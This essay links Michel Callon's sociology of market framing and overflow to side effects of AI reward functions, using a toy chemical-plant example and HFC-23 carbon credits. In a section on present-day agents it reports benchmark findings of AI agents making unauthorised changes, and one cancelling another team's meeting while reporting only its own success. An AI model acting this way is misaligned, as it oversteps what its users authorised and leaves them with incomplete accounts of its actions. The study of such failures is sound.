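# Market framing, overflow and the side effects of AI objectives

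## What market prices and reward functions leave out

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction brings to people who take no part in it. A common example is a chemical plant that discharges toxic waste into a river. The sociologist Michel Callon (1998), in *The embeddedness of economic markets in economics*, explains that the waste harms fishermen, bathers and other users of the river, who have to spend money to carry on as before and receive no compensation. The plant's managers decide how much to produce by comparing what customers pay with what materials and labour cost, without counting the fishermen's losses.

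People who design artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem. Many AI systems learn or plan by maximising a numerical score. Whoever writes the scoring rule decides which consequences raise or lower the score, and any other consequence has no influence on what the system does. Sociologists of markets and researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) have both studied what such calculations leave out, mostly without reference to each other.

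### Costs and benefits outside the deal

Callon gives the general definition of externalities in a conference talk, *Actor-Network Theory* (1998). Three parties, A, B and C, negotiate a contract, each weighing the possible decisions by its own interests. Their decision also affects X, Y and Z, who took no part in the negotiation and could not defend their own interests. Those effects are the externalities. The plant's pollution is a negative one. Callon's positive example is a pharmaceutical company that patents a new molecule. The patent protects the company, but filing it discloses information that competitors can use for free in their own research.

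The fishermen's loss is an externality because the plant's managers leave it out of the calculation behind their decision, whether or not they know about it. Callon adds that the parties could not finish calculating without such omissions, since a buyer and a seller who tried to trace every consequence of a sale would never agree on a price. He calls the boundary around what they count a *frame*, and he holds that something always crosses it, however much work people put into drawing it.

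Callon studied engineering at the Paris School of Mines, joined its Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation in 1968, and spent decades studying science and technology before turning to markets at the end of the 1990s. In the interview *From Innovation to Markets and Back* (Mallard and Callon, 2023), he insists that he has never been a sociologist and never will be. Callon (2009) credits markets with helping people to coordinate and reach compromises, but also calls them a constant source of negative externalities, some of them irreversible, for groups whose interests nobody considers.

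Writing about traders and firms, Callon argues that an agent needs three things to calculate a decision: a list of the possible states of the world, a ranking of those states, and knowledge of which actions produce which state. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error what earns it the most reward, starts from almost the same requirements.

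### Agents, states, actions and rewards

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the basic terms in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook. The *agent* is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives the *state*, a description of the environment at that moment, and chooses an *action*. One step later it receives a new state and a single number, the *reward*.

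A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, such as "when the tank is too hot, open the cooling valve". The *reward function* is the rule that produces the reward, which is a number. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a function of the state and the action taken. In Sutton and Barto's *Introduction*, the agent's only objective is to maximise the total reward it receives over the long run. A plant manager might avoid polluting the river out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit, but this kind of agent will avoid it only if doing so increases its total reward.

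One of the textbook's own illustrations comes close to Callon's plant. The agent controls a bioreactor, a large vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces a useful chemical. Its actions are target temperatures and stirring rates. Its states consist of sensor readings, together with the ingredients in the vat and the chemical wanted. Its reward might be the rate at which the chemical comes out. What else leaves the vat, and where it goes, makes no difference to that reward. (Control engineers, as Sutton and Barto mention in a footnote, already call the environment the "plant".)

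Alignment researchers usually illustrate the resulting problem with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper that did much to define the field's early agenda. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and avoiding the vase adds no reward.

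The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but only if they thought of the vase beforehand. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. More generally, they argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. They class this as a fault in the objective, which would remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data. A more capable robot would therefore still break the vase if the quickest route went through it, and would find that route more reliably.

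The same paper links side effects to economics in passing. Amodei and colleagues write that avoiding side effects is a proxy for what people really care about, avoiding negative externalities, and that there is no need to prevent a side effect everyone likes. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) build a framework on that link in *Rethinking Optimization*. They treat the unintended consequences of optimisation as externalities, meaning costs or benefits to third parties that the objective function does not reflect. In their example, a company assigns its employees time slots at the water cooler. This shortens the queue but ends the conversations that used to happen in it, and collaboration suffers. The objective function did not include those conversations as a benefit, so optimising it did nothing to preserve them.

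### An AI runs the plant

It is easy to imagine an AI running Callon's plant. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that the materials company ENEOS Materials would formally adopt a reinforcement learning algorithm at one of its chemical plants, after the algorithm had controlled a distillation column there for almost a year. The system is now a routine part of operations, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. In November 2026, Yokogawa made AI functions standard in its main plant control system, according to its announcement of CENTUM R7.02 (2026).

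The plant in the following example is invented, and its reward is presumably much cruder than anything a real operator would use. An AI agent chooses among three plans and earns 1 point for every tonne of product. The *idle* plan produces nothing. The *careful* plan produces 6 tonnes and puts 1 unit of waste into the river. The *fast* plan produces 10 tonnes and discharges 5 units. Each unit of waste costs the fishermen 2, in the same currency as the points, and a tonne really is worth 1 to the people who make and buy it. (That anyone can express a fisherman's loss in the currency of tonnes is a large assumption, which the example simply makes.)

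| Plan | Tonnes | Reward | Units of waste | Fishermen's loss | True net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The agent compares rewards of 0 for shutting the plant, 6 for careful and 10 for fast, and picks fast. If we subtract the fishermen's loss of 2 per unit of waste, fast is worth 10 − (5 × 2) = 0, the same as shutting the plant, and careful is worth 6 − (1 × 2) = 4. Moving from careful to fast adds 4 tonnes, worth 4, and 4 units of waste, which cost the fishermen 8.

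Better information would not change the agent's choice. Suppose the operators install a perfect sensor in the river and add its readings to the state. The agent can now predict the discharge exactly, but it still picks fast because its reward does not depend on the readings. The size of the harm makes no difference either. If fast yielded 6.1 tonnes and careful yielded 6.0, the agent would still pick fast, whether the extra tenth of a tonne came with 5 units of waste or 500. This is the indifference that Amodei and colleagues describe.

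Subtracting 2 points for each unit of waste changes the rewards to 0, 4 and 0, so the agent picks careful. But this fix requires the designer to know that the fishermen exist, that the discharge is what hurts them, and that the right penalty is 2 points per unit. The example stipulates all three facts. A real river also has bathers and, in Callon's phrase, "other users", so the designer would again have to list everything the agent might harm, as with the vases.

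The repaired plant still harms the fishermen. They lose 2 under the careful plan, and the calculation includes no compensation for them. The column of true net values adds gains and losses across different people, so it shows which plan produces the most value overall but not whether the fishermen are treated fairly.

### The same pattern in present-day agents

Many of today's AI agents are language models that follow written instructions and use software tools. Unlike the agent in the plant, which maximises a one-line objective, they have some sense from training of what users would object to, but they still cause damage outside the task.

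*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the request was about only one. The share was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal, all of which would have passed a test that checked only the goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The researchers measured whether changes were authorised rather than whether they did damage, so some may have bothered nobody.

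*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to that of the fishermen. It gave agents a task that needed something another task was already using, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. One agent had to book a room for a client meeting of eight people and found the only suitable one taken by a team's recurring meeting. It cancelled that meeting, booked the room, and reported only that the client meeting was arranged. Across 17 models, 44.5% of runs ended with the agent's own task complete and the other task broken. Every case included a conflict by design, so the result shows what agents often do when someone else's interest is in the way, not how often this happens in ordinary work. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

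### Can an objective count everything that matters?

The vase, the river and the meeting room all raise the question of whether anyone can write an objective that counts every harm that pursuing it causes. Such an objective would be a *sealed objective*.

The test allows harm that the objective counts. The repaired plant causes the fishermen a loss of 2, but the reward function includes that loss and the agent weighs it against 6 tonnes. Whether the fishermen should have to bear it is a separate question. The test also doesn't measure usefulness. In this small model, an agent that always idled would pass, but it would give up the 4 points available from the careful action. Outside the model, even idling may hurt someone, such as a hospital waiting for the plant's product.

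Timing also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses the risks of a misspecified reward function that designers set once, before the agent has learned anything about its environment. It suggests either limiting the agent's capabilities, which also makes the agent less useful, or letting the agent keep learning people's preferences while it works. Designers who choose the second option hope to correct the objective fast enough instead of writing it completely in advance.

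Alignment researchers have also tried to avoid the list of vases without waiting for corrections. Their main device is the *impact penalty*, or impact regularizer, which lowers the agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes its environment. Amodei and colleagues sketched the idea in 2016, and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans explain its appeal in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). They divide a reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task. Designers get the first part roughly right because they were thinking about the task, but the second has to cover everything else that could go wrong. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can serve as a rough substitute for the second part.

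At the plant, such a penalty might make the agent slow down even if the designer had never heard of the fishermen, because working fast alters the river more than working carefully. It might also penalise the agent for cleaning up waste that an earlier owner left, since that alters the river too.

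## Framing and overflow in Michel Callon's sociology of markets

The agent at the hypothetical chemical plant could choose between its plans because someone had already specified the plans, what each would produce and how many points each would earn. In his work on markets, Callon examines how people in real economies become able to make such choices. Buyers and sellers rarely start with a list of options and their outcomes, and he argues that someone has to create one before they can calculate.

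### What people need in order to calculate

Callon's three conditions match the parts of a decision problem almost one for one. The list of possible states of the world corresponds to the set of states, the ranking of those states to the reward function, and the knowledge of which actions produce which states to a model of how the environment responds. There are two differences. A reward function specifies how much better one outcome is than another, while a ranking gives only their order. A reinforcement learning agent can also discover the effects of its actions by trial and error, so it doesn't need to know them in advance.

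In his *Introduction* to *The Laws of the Markets*, the 1998 collection he edited, Callon describes each state as a list of actors and goods and a distribution of the goods among the actors. If the fishermen are not on the list, their loss does not appear in any state that the plant's managers could rank.

Callon argues that real calculations use written figures, instruments and the work of several people, rather than simply taking place in people's heads. He therefore writes of *calculative agencies*, because the word "agent" puts too much weight on the individual. He also rejects the idea that some cultures teach people to calculate and others teach them to be generous. Bai Gao's chapter in the collection describes how Japan after the Second World War adopted new criteria of efficiency that favoured cooperation and the long term. Callon argues that if culture cannot explain even this change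 from one way of calculating to another, it can hardly explain why people calculate at all, so he looks for the explanation in the equipment they use.

The conditions are hardest to meet when people do not know what might happen, which Callon takes to be the usual situation. Economists have proposed contingent contracts, which the parties agree in advance to revise if specified events occur. But the less the parties can foresee, the more often they have to renegotiate, until they are in such constant contact that they can no longer make a deal and then part. Shared customs and rules also help, but every rule leaves some room for interpretation, and people can settle what it means only by talking to each other.

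The American sociologist Mark Granovetter argued instead that people can make decisions under uncertainty because they already belong to networks of relationships. Callon agrees that they belong to such networks, but asks how two people ever manage to ignore enough of their relationships to settle on a price. In his conference talk, he calls the market of separate, calculating strangers a "rare, artificial latecomer".

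Callon finds a very simple frame in the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's account of gifts. Someone who returns a present within the hour seems to be paying for it. If the return present comes a year later, the giver can experience the original present as generosity. In his reading, the same person giving the same present calculates when the expected return is inside the frame of the decision, and doesn't when it is outside.

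### The strawberry auction

To sell a good, people also have to cut its existing ties to its makers, users and surroundings, which Callon calls *disentanglement*. The buyer can then take the good away and owe the seller nothing more, so the two are "quits" and can go back to being strangers.

Callon's main example comes from a study that the sociologist Marie-France Garcia published in 1986. Growers of table strawberries in Sologne, a region of central France, used to make uncoordinated deals with intermediaries they knew personally. In the early 1980s an auction replaced these arrangements. Every day the growers brought their strawberries to a purpose-built warehouse and set them out in batches. Each batch had a data sheet, and the auctioneer entered the data into a computer to make a catalogue for the buyers. The layout of the auction room hid buyers and sellers from each other, but everyone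 could see the auctioneer and an electronic board showing prices. The auctioneer started high and lowered the price until somebody bought.

Much of this equipment limited what entered the calculation. The grading criteria did not include who had grown the fruit, and the layout of the room presumably made it harder for a buyer to favour an old acquaintance. The warehouse also brought in new information by letting growers see their own batches next to their competitors', which they could not do when intermediaries collected the fruit locally.

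A young adviser at the regional chamber of agriculture, who had studied economics at university, did much to set up the auction. He used the textbook model of perfect competition as his plan. In that model no seller is large enough to move the price, and in the auction each batch was only a small part of the supply. All trade took place at one time and in one place, and nobody had to buy or sell.

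Callon concludes that *homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economics textbooks, does exist, but only where people have built the conditions for him. Garcia explained the change with Bourdieu's idea of a "theory effect", in which a theory helps to bring about the world it describes. In his conversation with Mallard, Callon objects that this explanation severely underestimates the role of the material devices.

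One auction cannot show that markets generally come about like this, especially since Callon presents it as the purest example of market organisation. But it does count against the explanations he rejects. Growers who had always sold through acquaintances began to trade like the calculating traders of economics textbooks once they had a warehouse, a catalogue and a price board, and it is hard to believe that their minds or their culture had changed in so short a time.

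The auction still left plenty out of its prices. Callon's example, in the same conversation, is the effect of pesticides on people's health.

### Why frames leak

Somebody could perhaps add the pesticides to the calculation, but Callon claims that some connections would escape even if the parties tried to deal with all of them. His reason is that the things people use to stabilise a transaction also connect it to the other worlds in which people use them. He calls these things *boundary objects*, a term he takes from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star for things that people in several different worlds use at once.

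Callon gives the example of a car sale. The parties have reduced the transaction to a buyer, a seller and a vehicle, and legal ownership is clear before and after the sale. But the car also contains its maker's know-how. If the buyer is a company, its engineers can take the car apart and work out how the manufacturer built it. He argues that no property right can prevent this except by preventing the sale. The manufacturer could add a clause that forbids dismantling, but somebody would have to enforce it, and the know-how would still be in the car.

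Callon concludes that complete framing is "a contradiction in terms". A sale involves objects or people with what he calls an "irreducible autonomy", which we can read as abilities that the contract did not create and cannot remove. Someone buying a car, for example, wants it for those abilities, but they can also have effects outside the deal. A car with no features that could have such effects would be of no use to the buyer.

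This holds well for cars and workers. Money is a harder case, since coins and banknotes seem designed to change hands without carrying anything with them. Callon answers with the work of the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who showed that people keep attaching personal ties to money, as when a grandmother gives her granddaughter silver coins. Money can therefore carry a tie, but it may not do so when a customer hands a stranger a banknote for a coffee.

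The argument also does not establish how much a leak matters. If a family buys the car and never looks under the bonnet, the manufacturer's know-how leaves the factory but has no effect. Callon shows at most that something always crosses the frame, whereas the test for a sealed objective concerns only consequences that matter.

Callon does allow for the opposite extreme, a pure gift, in which the giver takes no return into account. The frame is then empty, and everything is outside it.

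### The openings that a frame needs

Callon makes a stronger claim in *An Essay on Framing and Overflowing*, his other contribution to the 1998 collection. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Overflows and undertows*, he writes that framing is always incomplete, and that without this incompleteness it would be "wholly ineffectual".

Callon gave perhaps his clearest explanation in a 2024 reply to reviewers, which *Reviews of Michel Callon's Markets in the Making* (Roth, 2024) reproduces in part. He asks what a worker with no initiative would be worth, or a machine that nobody could adapt to new circumstances, or a draught horse too domesticated to improvise. An employer frames a job by setting hours, duties and instructions, but also counts on the worker to do sensible things that aren't in the instructions. A frame that prevented all of those things would remove much of the reason for hiring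 anyone.

Goods also depend on outside connections. In his conversation with Mallard, Callon points out that an Airbus A380 cannot take off without fuel contracts, control towers, insurers and international regulations. An airline that buys one needs these connections to stay in place, though most of them are not part of the sale.

Research on contracts provides some independent support for Callon's account. Araujo, in *Markets, Market Making and Marketing*, draws on the legal scholar Hugh Collins, who found that contractual relationships succeed only with communication, cooperation and shared expectations. Araujo notes that all of these are overflows in Callon's terms. A company that insists on its contractual rights too early in a dispute may signal that it does not care about the relationship, which makes a compromise less likely. Courts also look beyond a contract's wording when they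 settle disputes.

The need for openings in the frame is especially strong in financial markets. Traders want to calculate everything, but the news that moves prices usually comes from somewhere they were not looking. Callon, discussing a study by Mitchel Abolafia, observes that traders can never settle on a permanent frame, because they have to keep watching what lies outside it.

These examples support the claim that a working frame needs some openings, but not that it needs any particular one. The worker's initiative and the plant's toxic waste both count as overflows, but the employer benefits from the initiative, while a plant that found a way to stop discharging waste could still make chemicals. Anyone who cites Callon to excuse a specific harm has to show separately that the market could not work without that harm.

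### Accident or rule

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether framing or overflow is normal. In the 1998 essay, Callon contrasts two attitudes. In the first, framing happens by itself, and an overflow is an accident that someone should correct. In the second, overflow is normal, and a frame is fragile and takes substantial investment to achieve. He associates the second attitude with constructivist sociology, which studies the work behind arrangements that most people take for granted.

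Callon borrows the idea of a frame from the sociologist Erving Goffman and uses the theatre to show how much framing requires. When a character dies on stage, nobody in the audience calls an ambulance. Though it seems effortless, this depends on a building and its equipment, actors who have trained for years and rehearsed for hours, an audience that knows how to behave, and a script that limits what the characters can do to each other. Without these, Callon writes, framing a performance would be inconceivable.

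The two attitudes lead to different responses to overflow. Someone who regards the plant's pollution as an accident looks for a missing price or rule, and expects the market to work properly once it is in place. Someone who thinks overflow is normal also asks who will pay to maintain the new arrangement and what new overflows it will produce. Callon says explicitly that constructivist sociologists, who take the second view, still accept that people can build frames and that the goal is worth pursuing.

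The strawberry auction supports the sociologists' claim that framing takes money and effort, since it took a building, a computer and a good deal of persuasion to get growers and buyers to trade as economics textbooks describe. The claim that overflow is "the rule" is harder to settle with evidence, because any sale has an indefinite number of connections to the rest of the world, and an observer who wants to find more overflows can always list more connections.

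Building a market can itself produce overflows. Araujo, following the economist Brian Loasby, treats a market as an investment that lowers the cost of trading even for people who paid nothing towards it. In August 1981 Apple ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "Welcome IBM. Seriously". Araujo takes it as a sign that Apple knew IBM's spending would enlarge the market for everyone, though critics often call it a blunder because IBM later became synonymous with the personal computer.

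### How overflow differs from externality

Apple's benefit from IBM's spending is an externality in the ordinary economic sense. Callon, in his conversation with Mallard, describes externalities as a special case of overflow, a broader concept in several respects.

An overflow can affect someone who took part in the deal, whereas externalities, as Callon defines them in his talk, affect only outsiders. For example, when an engineering company buys a car and learns how the manufacturer built it, the know-how passes to the buyer. An overflow can also be a connection that nobody has yet noticed, rather than a recognised cost or benefit. Overflows can occur outside markets too, since Callon holds that all action takes place within frames of some kind.

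Economists classify externalities as market failures, which implies that a market without them would work properly. Callon's larger disagreement with economists is over this implication. He tells Mallard that "markets work because they fail", meaning that no market could function without externalities.

Callon also doubts that repairs ever eliminate externalities entirely. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people involved in an externality can negotiate an efficient solution. Callon accepts that people can bring an externality into their calculations in this way, but adds that other externalities then appear. For example, the pharmaceutical company's patent is an attempt to frame its property rights, but it also informs its rivals. Similarly, when a chemical company purifies its products, the process creates by-products that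 the company does not control.

An economist could grant most of this without giving up the concept of market failure. In the example of the invented plant, counting the fishermen's loss makes the careful plan the better one, and a further effect that nobody noticed would not change that if it were small enough. Callon's examples show that a repair can create new overflows, but to conclude that repairs merely move the problem around, he would also need to show that the new overflows are usually as bad as the old ones.

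### Miller's objection

The anthropologist Daniel Miller objected in 2002 that Callon had mistaken the economists' abstract picture of a market for what people do in one. Araujo summarises Miller's example of a car sale. To understand why someone buys a particular car, we need to know how she lives, what she can afford and what she will use it for. We also need to know the salesperson's quota and commission, and the dealership's relationship with the manufacturer. Miller argued that businesses make sales and profits by building up such entanglements, and that the brief moment when the car stands apart from them explains very little.

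Miller and Callon agree that these ties exist but differ about what they do. In his talk, five years before Miller's article, Callon rejected the view that markets rest on a foundation of personal and social relationships. He held that people actively push such relationships out of the frame, in one place and for a limited time, to complete a sale. Yet just before this he had said that framing can survive only if some connections remain outside it, which makes those connections sound rather like a foundation.

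The two statements are compatible because Miller's evidence is mostly about the reasons for a sale, while Callon's claim is about how the sale ends. A long commute may be why someone wants a car, but the contract does not have to mention the commute, and the seller gains no say over it. In Callon's account, the buyer pays, the seller hands over the keys, and neither owes the other anything further.

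Sales that leave the parties with continuing obligations would test the claim better. Someone who buys a car on credit with a five-year warranty remains tied to the lender and the manufacturer for years. Callon could answer that the loan and the warranty are frames too, since they specify which ties survive the sale. That seems right, but it makes being "quits" a matter of degree.

Araujo agrees with Callon that economic calculation is a distinct activity, even though people weigh up many things when they buy a car. Without calculation, he argues, little would distinguish a market from any other kind of exchange. But he prefers an amendment by another sociologist, Don Slater, who put the transfer of property, rather than calculation, at the centre of market transactions. He also thinks Callon is so enthusiastic about frames that he neglects the impurities that keep real markets going.

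The argument continued for several years. Callon replied to Miller in *Why virtualism paves the way to political impotence* (2005). "Virtualism" is Miller's term for the power of economists' abstractions to reshape real life to match them. Miller answered with *Reply to Michel Callon* (2005) in the next issue of the same journal.

### Who makes the market?

A separate criticism concerns Callon's claim, in his introduction to the 1998 collection, that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy" rather than merely observing it. Sociologists call this idea *performativity*, and Callon's model case is the adviser in Sologne.

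In 2007, Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah attacked the idea that economic theory can create markets, using the example of the auctions in which the US Federal Communications Commission sells licences to use radio frequencies. Many economists regarded these auctions as a triumph of game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions, and some sociologists had treated them as a case of theory creating a market. Mirowski and Nik-Khah argued that telecommunications companies had hired game theorists to press for rules that suited the companies, and that these commercial interests explained the auctions' design better than the theory did. They thought Callon and his followers had too readily accepted economists' account of their own importance.

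In his conversation with Mallard, Callon responds to a related complaint, that the 1998 collection privileged neoclassical economics. He says he chose it because everyone knows it, or thinks they do, and that the same demonstration would work for other schools of economics. He uses "economics" to include accounting, marketing and any other organised knowledge that helps to run an economy.

This answers the charge of favouritism but not the question of who was paying the game theorists. It also makes the performativity claim harder to refute, because almost any expertise used in a market now counts as economics. The Sologne case is open to the same doubt. Callon says that the adviser succeeded through alliances and skill, so the growers who backed him may have mattered as much as his textbook. The objection is less of a problem for the idea of framing, because bidders had to calculate within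 the auction rules whether theorists or telephone companies wrote them.

### Callon's later version

In their appreciation *Michel Callon (1945–2025)* (2025), Koray Caliskan and Alexandre Mallard credit Callon with having "transformed our very understanding of economies". He had kept reworking his account of markets for more than twenty years. His *Markets in the Making* (2021) divides the construction of a market into five kinds of framing, with a chapter on each: turning things into goods that can change owners, equipping buyers and sellers to evaluate them, organising encounters, attaching buyers to particular goods, and working out prices.

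The chapter on attachment addresses much of what Miller had accused Callon of ignoring. It discusses how sellers get a stranger to want something, which the 1998 account of the car sale had passed over. The book's account of goods also pairs disentanglement with a new entanglement. Callon coined the word *passivaction*, which he admits is barbaric, for this kind of framing. Such framing makes a thing predictable enough to sell while leaving it able to act in unexpected ways.

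Roth, a market designer who once wrote an article with Callon, enjoyed the book but had reservations. Callon states in it that there is no competition without innovation, and that this rule has no exceptions. "Rules that brook no exceptions worry me", Roth comments. He was writing about competition, but Callon's claim that no framing can ever be complete has the same form, and Callon supports it with one general argument and a collection of well-chosen cases.

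The book also gives more attention to the people whom overflows affect. Callon had written in 2009 that the very functioning of markets "spawns matters of concern", meaning problems that people take up and argue about. In the preface to *Markets in the Making*, he describes criticism of markets as part of how they change. People who object to an overflow may get the market reframed, and the new frame produces overflows of its own. But people can only object to overflows they know about. Callon tells Mallard that some go unnoticed because nobody has documented them properly, or because the instruments to detect and measure them do not exist.

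## How an overflow is measured, priced and brought into the market

People can know about an overflow for years before it affects anyone's decisions. An overflow from a chemical plant changes what the plant does only if the managers include it in their calculations. Callon calls this redrawing of the frame *reframing*, and economists call it internalising an externality.

### From dioxin to money

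Callon's *Introduction* gives the example of a factory that releases dioxin, a toxic by-product that can cause cancer. Somebody has to notice the release and get others to acknowledge it, and then somebody has to measure it, which requires what Callon calls a *metrology*, meaning the instruments, units and procedures that make an effect measurable. For dioxin, these include the laboratory experiments and epidemiological studies that link the grams released to the probability of cancer.

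Even with proof of the connection, the managers can't work out how much to spend on prevention until they put deaths and filters in a common unit, money. Suppose a filter costs €1 million a year and prevents one death every five years. The factory would then be paying €5 million for each death it avoids, and the managers can compare that with whatever value a court or regulator puts on a life.

Money comes last in Callon's account, and he writes that "alone it can do nothing". A charge on each gram of dioxin would be useless if nobody could count the grams. The managers also need a reason to care about the figure, and the law provides it. Callon argues that calculation makes no sense without property rights, because otherwise nobody could attribute an action and its results to anyone.

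His example concentrates on the instruments, which settle only part of the problem. *Environmental Damage as Negative Externality*, a sociological paper on how societies define and internalise such harms, separates *epistemic* uncertainty from *moral* uncertainty. Better epidemiology reduces doubt about how many people the dioxin kills, but it cannot settle whether €5 million is the right value for a life, or whether it is acceptable to weigh a life against a filter at all. The paper treats the whole process as political, and the moral question seems unavoidably so.

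### Taxes and bargains

Economists have two classic ways to internalise an externality. Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), proposed a tax on the harmful activity. In its modern form, the tax equals the damage that one more unit of the activity does to other people. The other way is bargaining between the people involved, which Coase described in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960).

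In the invented plant that the AI agent runs, Pigou's tax is the charge of 2 per unit of waste that made the agent pick the careful plan. Any charge between 1 and 6 would lead to the same choice, since below 1 the fast plan still earns more, and above 6 the agent shuts the plant. The regulator has this much room for error only because the agent has so few plans to choose from. If the plant could adjust its discharge by the litre, any error in the charge would change how much it discharged. Either way, the regulator needs a meter on the pipe and at least a rough idea of what the waste costs the fishermen.

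If there is no tax and the law lets the plant discharge as much as it likes, moving from the fast plan to the careful one would save the fishermen 8 and cost the plant 4. Both sides would therefore gain if the fishermen paid the plant between 4 and 8 to switch. If the law instead gives the fishermen a right to a clean river, the plant has to buy their permission to discharge. The careful plan earns the plant 6 and does the fishermen 2 of damage, so there is room for a deal. The fast plan would earn the plant only 4 more and do another 8 of damage, so the plant won't pay for it. The plant uses the careful plan in both cases, but who pays whom depends on the law.

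The fishermen know their own losses, so no official has to estimate the damage here. But they do need to know that the plant is the cause. That may be obvious when dead fish float past, but linking dioxin to cancer takes an epidemiologist. Coase's argument also assumes that rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, but bargaining is expensive when there are thousands of victims. Coase knew this, and much of his article is about what courts should do when bargaining is too expensive.

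### The landfill option

Both solutions work at the plant because the river is the only place for the waste to go. Suppose the engineers offer a fourth plan, *landfill*, which produces 9 tonnes and discharges nothing into the river. It buries 4 units of waste instead, and each unit costs nearby residents 3. Nobody charges the plant for burying waste.

| Plan | Tonnes | Reward without the river charge | Reward with the river charge | True net value |
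|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Landfill | 9 | 9 | 9 | −3 |

Without the river charge, the agent picks the fast option, which has a true value of 0. Adding the charge makes it switch to the landfill option, which has a true value of 9 − (4 × 3) = −3. This is worse than both the original result and closing the plant, even though the charge was exactly right for the river.

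Bargaining does no better, because the people next to the landfill have no part in it. The plant and the fishermen together gain 9 from landfill and only 4 from the careful option, so they will agree on landfill whichever of them holds the right to the river.

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, 1956) describes the general problem. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for full efficiency, meeting more of the others may take it further from the best achievable result. At the plant, the conditions are that every harm carries its full price. As long as burying waste is free, the best river charge is no longer 2, because any charge above 0.2 moves the agent from fast to landfill. A regulator who controls only the river charge should therefore keep it below 0.2, where it has no effect.

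The theorem shows that a partial repair can make things worse, not that it usually does. If each buried unit cost the neighbours 1 instead of 3, landfill would be worth 5, and the river charge would have led the agent to a better plan than the careful one. The repair does net harm only if a buried unit costs more than 2.25. Callon's claim that other externalities appear when people internalise one is true in either case. Whether the reframing was a good idea depends on the size of the new externality, which somebody also has to measure.

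The regulator can correct this by charging for burial as well. With the river charge in place, any burial charge above 1.25 per unit returns the agent to the careful plan. But by then the engineers may have thought of another way to dispose of the waste, such as an incinerator, that neither charge covers.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

The river charge at least reduced the plant's harm to the river, but in carbon markets, some payments for destroying a pollutant gave factories a reason to produce more of it.

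The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, gave industrialised countries emissions targets and let them meet them partly by paying for reductions elsewhere. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) covered projects in developing countries, which had no targets. Joint Implementation covered projects in other industrialised countries, mostly in the former Soviet bloc. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it prevented from being emitted, and a buyer could use the credit to emit an extra tonne.

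Defining "the equivalent" of a tonne of carbon dioxide took a lot of work. In *Making things the same* (2009), Donald MacKenzie examines how carbon markets make different gases commensurable. The usual method is to compare how much warming a tonne of each causes over 100 years. HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants, was officially rated at 11,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The rating rose to 14,800 for the protocol's second period, so destroying a tonne of it earned 26% more credits. In *Civilizing markets* (2008), Callon counts the scientists who build these equivalences as economic agents, because they directly help to set the price of a permit.

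HFC-23 is a waste gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for Teflon. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that the waste typically amounts to between 1.5% and 4% of the HCFC-22. At 3%, each tonne of HCFC-22 comes with 30 kilograms of HFC-23, and destroying it earns 351 credits, worth €3,510 at €10 each. In the mid-2000s, destroying that much waste cost about €90 and a tonne of HCFC-22 sold for about €1,600, so a factory could earn more than twice as much from destroying the waste as from selling the HCFC-22.

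The number of credits also depended on a baseline, the amount the factory would have emitted without the scheme. Nobody can measure emissions that never happened, so the CDM's rules estimated them from the past. The rule-makers had seen the danger early. A 2010 note by the methodology panel of the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, describes two caps. A factory could earn credits only on output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. Its creditable waste rate could not exceed 3%, or its lowest past rate if that was lower.

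These caps stopped a factory from earning more by letting its waste rate climb to 5%. But a factory with a cap of 3% that improved its process and cut the rate to 1.5% would lose half its credits, worth about €1,750 per tonne of refrigerant. Before the scheme, operators had a good reason to reduce the waste, because doing so yields more HCFC-22, but the credits gave them a much stronger incentive to keep producing it.

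Lambert Schneider, a carbon market specialist, studied the CDM factories in 2011. According to Calel's summary in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider found that the safeguards had failed and that the scheme appeared to have encouraged factories to make more HFC-23. Schneider put much of the blame on the assumption that, without the scheme, factories would have kept their waste at or above its historical rate. Calel found the evidence compelling but thought the incentives came from a more fundamental institutional failure that a better baseline would not fix.

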